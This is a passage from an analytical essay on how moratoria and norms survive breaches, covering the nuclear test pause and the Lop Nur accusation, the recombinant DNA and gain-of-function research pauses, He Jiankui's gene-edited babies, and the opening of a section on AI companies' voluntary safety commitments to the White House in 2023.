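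The American case became clearer in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, gave a speech in Geneva. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), he accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and of using decoupling to hide it. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests. American officials had also claimed since 2019 that Russia had carried out experiments with a very small nuclear yield.

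Nobody outside these governments can settle whether the charge is true. CTBTO (2026), the monitoring organisation, reported that its network detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level, so the organisation could not tell what had caused them. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, so it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Later reports put the alleged yield at only 10 tons.

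Decoupling makes the 500-tonne figure less reassuring. The most effective example on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent force of an explosion by a factor of 70. China's tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, where Liang reports that a factor of 20 to 40 is more likely. At a factor of 30, a 300-ton explosion would look like one of 10 tons. Liang also points out, however, that seismologists can detect much smaller events at old test sites by comparing them with records of earlier explosions. Chinese engineers would also have had to predict how well the cavity would muffle the explosion.

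The dispute is partly about what the norm covers. The United States, Britain and France interpret a ban on tests as a ban on any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. American officials say that the other nuclear powers accepted this meaning when they negotiated the treaty, but the text does not define a test explosion. Russia and China may have carried out tests that this interpretation forbids. If so, they may have gone no further than the Los Alamos scientists did in 1960. An American test "on an equal basis" could then be a similarly tiny explosion, though Trump has not ruled out a larger one.

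### The state of the norm in late 2026

American officials have since moved from accusing China of breaking the rule to questioning the norm itself. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February that he hoped for a discussion of "responsible nuclear testing behavior". The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2026) replied that the only responsible behaviour was not to test. In August, Yeaw said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing, according to Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026). In October, the US mission to the UN described the norm against testing as "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If other governments believed this,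 they would have less reason to expect restraint from anyone, or to think that anyone expected it of them.

So far, few seem to believe it. The United States cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty in 2025. A 179th country has since ratified the treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), which adds that the American position has put the voluntary halt itself in doubt. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the General Assembly in August that any resumption could trigger tests by others, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Support in Congress for testing also looks limited. Some Republican senators had considered proposing better preparation for very small explosive tests, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress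 Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* found that the Senate committee working on the defence bill considered no amendments on the subject.

Governments have also tried to address the suspicion directly. In May, Britain, France and the United States proposed talks among the five established nuclear powers on ways to detect tests of any size. American officials have been discussing the 2020 event with China, and CNN reported that the two sides had talked about visits to each other's nuclear sites, although Chinese officials denied proposing them. On 30 September the American nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. When Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from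 unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

Inspections or site visits would help most if the suspicions are mistaken. The United States believes it may be the only one of the three refraining completely from testing, while Russia and China say it is inventing an excuse to test. Both beliefs give the countries that hold them a reason to prepare for testing, and each side's preparations seem to confirm the other's suspicions. If China did test in 2020, a visit six years later might not reveal it, but regular access could still make another secret test harder.

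In October 2026, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told diplomats that there was still no state openly violating the treaty, but he called the challenges to it unprecedented (*The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The norm is eroding in what the American government is willing to say about it, even though no state openly breaks it.

### Why the first pause collapsed and the second has lasted

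| | 1958 to 1961 | Since the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | No agreed network, though atmospheric tests were easy to detect | 307 of 337 planned facilities certified by early 2026, but no inspections |
| Military need for tests | High, especially for the Soviet Union | Low for the United States, probably higher for China and India |
| Who openly tested | France, then the Soviet Union | China, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea |
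| Treaty around the norm | Still under negotiation | Signed by 188 states but not in force |
| Response of other leading powers | None resumed after the French tests; the United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union | Protests and often sanctions; none resumed |

The Soviet Union announced in advance the tests that ended the first pause, and any government could detect explosions of that size, so differences in monitoring do not explain why the pause ended. Monitoring mattered more before and after that point. Governments could not agree on how to police underground tests, so the pause rested on weakening promises for nearly three years, and the 1963 treaty left those tests out. With today's monitoring network, a large test anywhere would become an open breach within hours, but a very small one could remain in dispute for years, as has happened with Lop Nur.

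The military need for nuclear tests changed a great deal between the two pauses. By the end of 1958 the United States had carried out nearly 200 tests and the Soviet Union fewer than 90, and both were still designing warheads for their new missiles, so the Soviet Union had good reason to want more data. The United States now has the results of 1,054 tests, compared with China's 45, and spends billions of dollars a year on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. An analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service argues that renewed American testing would let Russia and China catch up. The United States therefore gives up little by not testing and benefits from a norm that preserves its lead, which makes its recent hostility to the norm harder to explain as military strategy.

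The effect of the violator's standing is clearest in the first pause. France and the Soviet Union both tested while monitoring was poor, warhead technology was still advancing and no treaty existed. The pause survived four French tests but ended within two weeks of the first Soviet one. France was a minor nuclear power, while the Soviet Union was the rival that the American pause was meant to restrain. Standing was not the only difference, because the Berlin crisis had raised tensions by the time the Soviet Union tested. Like France in the first pause, the countries that tested during the second had weapons that did not threaten to overturn the balance between Washington and Moscow.

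The second pause survived Chinese and French tests before the treaty opened for signature. Low military need and the end of the Cold War were probably enough to sustain it at that stage. The treaty helped more later. It gave India and Pakistan a standard to move towards after their tests, and its monitoring network confirmed North Korea's tests. It also makes openly resuming tests more awkward for its signatories, because 188 states have signed it.

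No superpower has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the second pause has never had the kind of breach that ended the first. Russia has said it would answer an American test. Kimball expects a chain reaction of tests, and the events of 1961 support his view. A slower response is possible this time, because the United States would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented underground test, giving its rivals that long to object or prepare their own tests. A second collapse might also be harder to reverse, because fallout helped push governments into the 1963 treaty, and new tests would almost certainly be underground, where they would frighten far fewer people.

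## Pauses in risky biological research and disputes over what they cover

A pause in risky biological research often leads to arguments about which studies it covers, because one expert may regard an experiment as vaccine research while another thinks it could create a pandemic virus. Biologists have had more trouble with such disagreements than governments have had with nuclear testing, where the existence of a tiny test can be disputed but a large one is unmistakable.

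### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, whose members included David Baltimore, published an open letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would give them genes from animal viruses. The pause would last until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

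Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, it was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can mean only that no breach came to light. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met with lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that nobody should attempt the most dangerous experiments yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH grants, but companies spending their own money did not have to follow them.

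Several things helped the pause end on agreed terms. The letter named the experiments and the condition for resuming them, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique, so the people best placed to go ahead with the experiments had publicly promised to wait. The meeting was only seven months away, and hardly any companies were yet hoping to sell a product.

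The guidelines had an early test in 1977, when researchers in San Francisco competing to isolate the insulin gene used material that an NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood the difference between approval and certification, and they destroyed the results and started again. The dispute stayed small because NIH could clarify its own rule and the researchers accepted its interpretation.

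Asilomar is a useful comparison for broken pauses because biologists first took the steps that Berg's committee called for, yet recombinant DNA experiments still multiplied after 1976. But no prominent scientist openly defied the pause, as one later defied calls for restraint in editing human embryos, so Asilomar can't show whether such a norm survives a breach.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions that could spread between ferrets. Such work is called gain-of-function research. Biologists use the term for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but in policy debates it usually means work that may make a pathogen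 more transmissible or harmful. In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions and leave out details that could help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers from around the world announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and experiments with existing viruses of that kind, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Fouchier acknowledged that he and the other organisers feared the government might stop the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said in an interview cited in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.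 The prospect of regulation seems to have influenced his restraint more than the actions of rival laboratories did.

The researchers extended the pause while governments reviewed their safety rules. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that anyone with approval from their own government and institution should go back to work. But governments had reached different decisions. Canada required the highest level of containment, level 4, for these viruses, while Dutch advisers were satisfied with an enhanced version of level 3.

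The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 with a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature anyway. Scientists who worked in the United States or had American funding were to wait until the US government had set its conditions. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released new policies in February.

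Nobody is known to have broken this pause either, but its ending was less convincing than Asilomar's. The organisers had asked for time to discuss the risks, and the researchers who wanted to resume decided when there had been enough discussion. Critics who thought the main question was still open could object to that decision as unwise but hardly as a breach, since the promised 60 days had ended ten months earlier.

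### The case for the research and the case against it

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that viruses mutate constantly, and that knowing which mutations are dangerous helps health agencies recognise threats early and decide which vaccines to prepare. Some also hope for drugs that work against whole families of viruses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Opponents reply that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is supposed to prevent, and that published results could help someone cause one deliberately. They think safer work, such as developing universal vaccines, could provide much of the benefit.

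Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of NIH in 2025, rejects the supporters' main claim. "The conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics," he said that May, as Reason (2025) reported.

Better accident records would help settle the argument, but no single body collects them. Some American laboratories must report certain incidents to federal agencies, while other incidents never become known outside the institution. Experts' estimates of the risk therefore differ widely. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory doing such work would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year. Fouchier used figures based on his own laboratory's precautions and calculated that it would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

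The two sides are bound to judge a breach differently. On Fouchier's view, a scientist who ignores a pause has committed little more than a procedural violation, while on Lipsitch and Inglesby's, the scientist has risked the lives of a great many people, nearly all of whom had no say in the experiment.

### The American funding pause and its exemptions

In October 2014, after a series of unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying for it. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying the projects it thought were covered.

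An agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said that it had initially affected 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Since NIH exempted nearly half of the projects, the pause's original scope probably included much work that officials considered valuable. But NIH granted these exemptions, whereas the flu laboratories in the earlier example could exempt themselves by declaring that some sick poultry counted as an outbreak.

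A review system then replaced the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, would examine proposals for work that researchers could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The White House had written its guidance for every agency that funded such work, but the Congressional Research Service found that no other department had released its own review process.

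The boundary soon caused a bitter dispute. EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, had used an NIH grant to work with altered bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics said both the pause and the later reviews should have covered this work. Defenders replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced its ability to spread. NIH agreed that the rules did not apply.

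The argument became much angrier after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. Republicans on a congressional committee concluded in 2024 that the pandemic had probably begun with a research accident, while the Democrats thought a natural origin was also plausible. Whether the earlier experiments broke the rule depends on what "enhanced" means and on what the researchers could have expected when they began, so finding the origin of COVID-19 would not settle that question.

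### What happened at Boston University

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported tests on a version of the COVID-19 virus that combined features of the original strain and the milder Omicron variant. It killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, which belonged to an unusually vulnerable breed. The original strain killed all the mice it infected, and Omicron killed none.

Newspapers reported that the university had created a deadly new strain, and NIH rebuked it for not asking permission. But the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the new virus was less lethal than the original. The university replied that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. It also said that NIH money had helped develop the tools but had not paid for the experiment, so it had no duty to tell the agency.

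The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about three features of the rule. The first was whether to compare the new virus with the original strain, which made it look weaker, or with Omicron, which made it look stronger. The second was whether to count only money spent directly on the experiment or also money for the tools. The third was whether to judge the work by its result or by what the scientists should have expected beforehand. The third matters most for safety, because a review that begins after the virus exists comes too late to prevent the risk.

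### Why an unclear boundary weakens condemnation

In the repeated game described earlier, Alder gained 2 from a breach and lost 3 a month later when Birch retaliated. Suppose Alder cares equally about both months, and Birch recognises a clear breach nine times out of ten but calls a doubtful experiment a breach only half the time. Alder's expected loss is then 2.7 for a clear breach, which exceeds the gain of 2, but only 1.5 for a doubtful experiment. Alder can therefore obey the clear part of the rule and still gain, on average, from repeated doubtful experiments.

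A boundary dispute also makes it harder for the other laboratories to act together. Suppose a boycott of Alder works only if at least four of the five others join, and each decides independently whether Alder broke the rule. The boycott succeeds about 92 per cent of the time if each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of seeing a breach, but about 19 per cent of the time if that chance is 50 per cent. Real laboratories talk to each other, which could help them agree, but the first to accuse Alder still risks losing a collaborator over a charge that nobody else supports.

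The other laboratories may be silent because they approve, are unsure or are afraid of being wrong, and someone considering a similar experiment can't tell which. Earlier experiments on norms suggest that some people will take silence as permission. An unclear rule can also discourage the most careful scientists from work it was never meant to stop, while bolder ones carry on.

Disputes over how a norm applies need not damage it if somebody has the authority to settle them. NIH had that authority only over work it funded, and in the Boston case the university denied that NIH had funded the work. The Wuhan and Boston disputes did add to the pressure on the government to redefine which research was covered.

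### Redrawing the boundary, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the Biden administration published rules that required special reviews for more studies and gave universities a year to prepare. The rules were still narrower than a proposal from the previous year that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

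On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace them and suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that research institutions had already drawn up plans to meet the 2024 requirements. Four days after the order, only NIH had explained how it would carry it out. In June it stopped funding such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) also ruled out requests for exceptions, which it had allowed in 2014.

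The government missed its own deadline for a replacement and published one on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. The ban covers the creation of "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

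A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that experts would expect to have a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing one of the seven outcomes. Scientists may do such work only after an independent body has checked that it does not belong in the banned category. Disputed cases therefore have a judge other than the laboratory or its funder, which the Wuhan and Boston disputes lacked. The body must report its recommendations publicly every year, so later applicants may learn from them. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work is not covered.

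The definition is still unclear. Many ordinary studies of viruses could involve one of the seven outcomes, so the policy's scope depends largely on what counts as a significant consequence. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh the potential harm against possible medical benefits. Two reviewers could therefore agree about how dangerous an experiment is and still disagree about whether the government has banned it. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objected that the broad categories could obstruct the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign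 collaboration* reported.

A broadly defined pause can include research whose danger is disputed. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept such projects on hold until the agency had issued detailed guidance and the new review body existed.

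On 24 November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described the projects as paused and listed no such guidance from NIH. One passage of the government's policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so NIH was either a week late or had until mid-January. NIH has also proposed replacing the guidelines that followed Asilomar with a biosafety policy for all hazardous biological research, and it was still considering that draft in late November.

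| Pause | Who declared it | What it covered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1975 | Leading biologists | Two named kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | An international meeting agreed on precautions, and NIH guidelines followed |
| 2012 to 2013 | Flu researchers | Making H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | The researchers decided that enough governments had set conditions |
| 2014 to 2017 | US government | New funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS | A government review system replaced it |
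| Since 2025 | US government | Funding for work on any agent that could have one of seven outcomes | Still in force in late November 2026 |

### Whether restrictions move the work elsewhere

Opponents of strict rules often argue that scientists will do the same experiments in another country or with private money. They have room to do so. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where many federal rules don't apply. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would require a new law.

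There is much less evidence that restrictions have caused such a move. The 2014 pause cannot explain why the Wuhan research, a popular example, went to China, because NIH approved the grant a few months before the pause began. The end of the H5N1 pause is slightly better evidence. Some laboratories abroad could resume their experiments in January 2013 while American ones had to wait, so a restriction in one country changed who could do the work first. But those foreign laboratories already existed, and Fouchier's had been a leader in the field before anyone proposed a pause.

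A proper test would compare grants, publications and the movement of scientists before and after a restriction, both in countries that imposed it and in countries that didn't. It would also need to measure the total amount of risky work, because a restriction could push some projects abroad and still reduce the overall danger. High-containment laboratories are expensive and take years to build, so a team that loses its funding can't easily start again elsewhere.

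Under the 2026 policy, a university with any federal life sciences funding must check all its research against the definitions and report privately funded projects that meet them. A scientist there could still replace a federal grant with a private one, but the government would find out. The policy only encourages companies with no federal funding to adopt similar checks.

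## Gene-edited babies and the punishment of a breach

No scientist appears to have openly broken the pauses on recombinant DNA or bird flu research. But in November 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had broken a similar norm, the one against starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The response was more united than most people face for breaking an informal norm. Other scientists condemned him within days, a court later sent him to prison, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment since.

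### What scientists had agreed by 2018

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that biologists developed in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen point so that the cell's repair machinery can rewrite it. A patient's children don't inherit changes to the patient's blood or liver cells, but changes to an embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the sperm or eggs, and so pass to later generations. Heritable editing means using an edited embryo, egg or sperm to start a pregnancy. Several countries let scientists edit embryos that they never implant.

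In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers' statement, called heritable editing "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee any use. David Baltimore, who chaired the committee, and Paul Berg, who sat on it, had both been behind the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. Unlike that letter, the 2015 statement set no timetable, and it left open who would judge whether society agreed.

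A 2017 report by the American academies suggested that regulators could one day allow heritable editing for certain serious diseases, and did not call for a moratorium or a ban, according to Zou, Li and Tao's *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025). In China, ministry guidelines from 2003 prohibited gene editing as a treatment for infertility, but *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* notes that such guidelines are harder to enforce than laws.

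### The announcement and the reaction

On 25 November 2018, after a journalist found the record of his clinical trial in a Chinese registry, He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced on YouTube that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* points out that doctors already had ways to stop a father from infecting his child. Three days later, He Jiankui presented the work at the second international summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong, and mentioned another pregnancy. By then, his secret breach had become common knowledge among the people who upheld the norm.

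In China, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, at first described the result as a historic breakthrough in preventing disease. But by the night of 26 November, 122 Chinese scientists had issued a statement calling the experiment "crazy", and He Jiankui's university had said he worked off campus without telling it. The authorities suspended his research on 29 November, and the university dismissed him in January.

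On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), his team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two of the women became pregnant and had three children between them. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

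The offence was practising medicine without a licence, because Chinese law did not yet treat heritable editing as a crime in itself. In March 2021 a criminal prohibition replaced the informal norm within China. It bans implanting an edited human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

### A looser rule and a call for a moratorium

While Chinese officials investigated the violator, leading scientists made the norm less demanding. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers called the experiment irresponsible but wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" from laboratory work to clinical trials. Their conditions included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", but no longer a broad societal consensus.

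They criticised He Jiankui for his weak medical justification, poor study design, treatment of the participants and secrecy, all of which a more careful scientist could correct. Campaigners who signed the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) objected instead that he had gone ahead without the consensus the 2015 statement required.

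In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 15 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a fixed moratorium, perhaps five years long, during which no country would allow heritable editing. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed its plan with other countries for about two years and established that its own society broadly agreed. The proposal would have given the norm a timetable and a procedure, which it lacked.

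Jennifer Doudna, who developed CRISPR with Charpentier, preferred strict regulation. She thought a moratorium would be indefinite and offer no route to responsible use. Her objection applies better to the word "moratorium" than to this proposal, which had a time limit. Other critics doubted that a moratorium would stop someone willing to ignore the existing norm. This objection is stronger, since He Jiankui had hidden his work and forged a document. But the proposal was aimed mainly at governments, which would have to decide whether to authorise the next experiment, and they never adopted it.

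He Jiankui's breach may have encouraged a second scientist. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to protect children from their mothers' HIV and later to prevent inherited deafness. Unlike He Jiankui, Rebrikov announced his plan in advance and said he would seek approval. The Russian health ministry considered such work premature, and Zou and colleagues report that he has not gone ahead because he never got permission.

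The norm's wording kept changing. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, were firmer. They wrote that scientists had not established that heritable editing was safe and effective, and that the public debate had not concluded, which again made society's view a separate condition.

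### Whether the norm recovered

By 2023 compliance and disapproval had both returned to about their earlier levels, so the norm had recovered by the usual test. But few people had wanted to break it, because heritable editing had hardly any potential patients and might harm the ones it had. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that it could help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, because most couples at risk can test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. The method also worked badly. Editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely test only a few cells before implanting the embryo.

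Both of these reasons for restraint have since weakened. In June 2026, Dieter Egli of Columbia University and his colleagues reported editing human embryos without the chromosomal damage that earlier methods caused, according to Brown's *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (2026). They used base editing, which rewrites DNA without cutting both strands. Meanwhile, some entrepreneurs want to produce healthier or more intelligent children rather than prevent rare diseases. Many experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because it depends on a great many genes, but the prospect makes the potential market far larger than a dozen births.

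Journalists reported in 2025 that three start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were interested in editing embryos for pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. Since about 2015, a clause that Congress must renew every year has prevented the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Preventive was reportedly considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, according to Undark. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal limits, although Origin Genomics has said it will follow federal and state rules.

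The norm still has active defenders. In May 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. One is an industry group whose members sell non-heritable treatments and could suffer from another scandal, so its support may reflect self-interest as well as principle.

South Africa provides better evidence of recovery. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines included a section on heritable editing that was more encouraging than other countries' rules. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), the national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns, and a public consultation began in October 2026. The council reversed itself although nobody had the power to penalise it.

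Disapproval among scientists may be weaker than it looks. In a 2026 press column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist reported hearing from scientists who secretly favour a more relaxed approach to embryo editing but are too timid to say so. The journalist presumed they had in mind what happened to He Jiankui. If that is right, his punishment has discouraged people from arguing against the norm as well as from breaking it. As in the experiment on Donald Trump's election, they could quickly start speaking up once they learn how many others agree.

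Some have begun to argue openly about the prohibition, including Tie in an opinion piece in the journal *Trends in Genetics* in September 2026. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports that in November the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the ethical case for the prohibition. Others want to turn the norm into binding rules. In the medical journal *JAMA*, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international standards, as *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reported.

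As with whaling, scientific uncertainty is becoming a weaker argument for the ban. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped to organise all three summits, told Undark that the technology was not ready but was "definitely getting there". If it becomes ready, the norm will depend on the requirement for societal consensus, and no institution can yet decide whether that consensus exists. The norm recovered from He Jiankui's breach, but nobody has yet broken it with a working method, wealthy investors and a government's permission.

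### Why He Jiankui was easy to isolate

Other scientists risked little by punishing He Jiankui. They did not depend on his money, products or protection, and many feared that a scandal would damage legitimate gene therapy, so condemning him also served their interests. They could also take away much of what he stood to gain. The court found that he had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", and a scientist's fame depends on other scientists, who can refuse to publish, fund or invite him. A company that gets its rewards from customers and investors has less to fear from its critics. A government that has tested a new weapon keeps what it learned even if other governments condemn the test.

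Other laboratories had no need to copy He Jiankui, either, because the births in Shenzhen did not make them less safe or put them out of business. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, by contrast, pushed Kennedy into resuming American ones. Embryo editing could create similar pressure if companies started to sell it for enhancement. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would then use it reluctantly, to keep up with others.

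His low standing also mattered. He Jiankui had no medical licence and was on unpaid leave from a university that quickly disowned him. He was not entirely isolated, though, because several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not raised a public alarm. At the summit, Baltimore called the case a failure of self-regulation caused by a lack of transparency (Wang, Chen and Li, 2018). The scientific community had failed to prevent the breach, and it united against him only after the case had drawn worldwide attention. If the Chinese government had treated the births as a national achievement, as *People's Daily* first did, foreign scientists could still have shunned him, but they could not have closed his laboratory or put him on trial.

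The prosecution also depended on offences other than breaking the norm, so a licensed doctor with a genuine ethics certificate would have been much harder to convict in 2019. A government can write its own law, and a company can look for a country whose law suits it. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found that none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it, so a company might still find somewhere to try it.

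Finally, it was obvious what He Jiankui had done and to whom. Nobody could argue, as Boston University did about its COVID-19 experiment, that the rule covered some other kind of work. The harm was less certain, since he reported that the twins were healthy, but three children would have to live with the result. When a government or company abandons a precaution against a rare disaster, it may be years before anyone is hurt, and there may never be an identifiable victim.

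A powerful violator would therefore lack most of the weaknesses that made He Jiankui easy to punish. One penalty that could still work against a rich company is withholding a tool it needs. The Broad Institute, a research centre that licenses base editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use for human germline modification, which includes editing embryos. A start-up that ignored this restriction could face a lawsuit however much money it had raised, but the licence would be of little use in a country whose courts did not enforce the patents.

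## What AI companies promised and the exceptions they wrote in

Other scientists could condemn He Jiankui at little risk. The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for the same customers and investors, so each has more to lose by keeping a safety promise that a rival ignores. From 2023, they published promises about how they would test their models, what protections they would add and when they would stop. Several included an exception in case a competitor was less careful.

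### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to let experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect the models from theft, and to publish reports on what each new model could do and how they had tested it. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House created no way of checking whether the companies complied.

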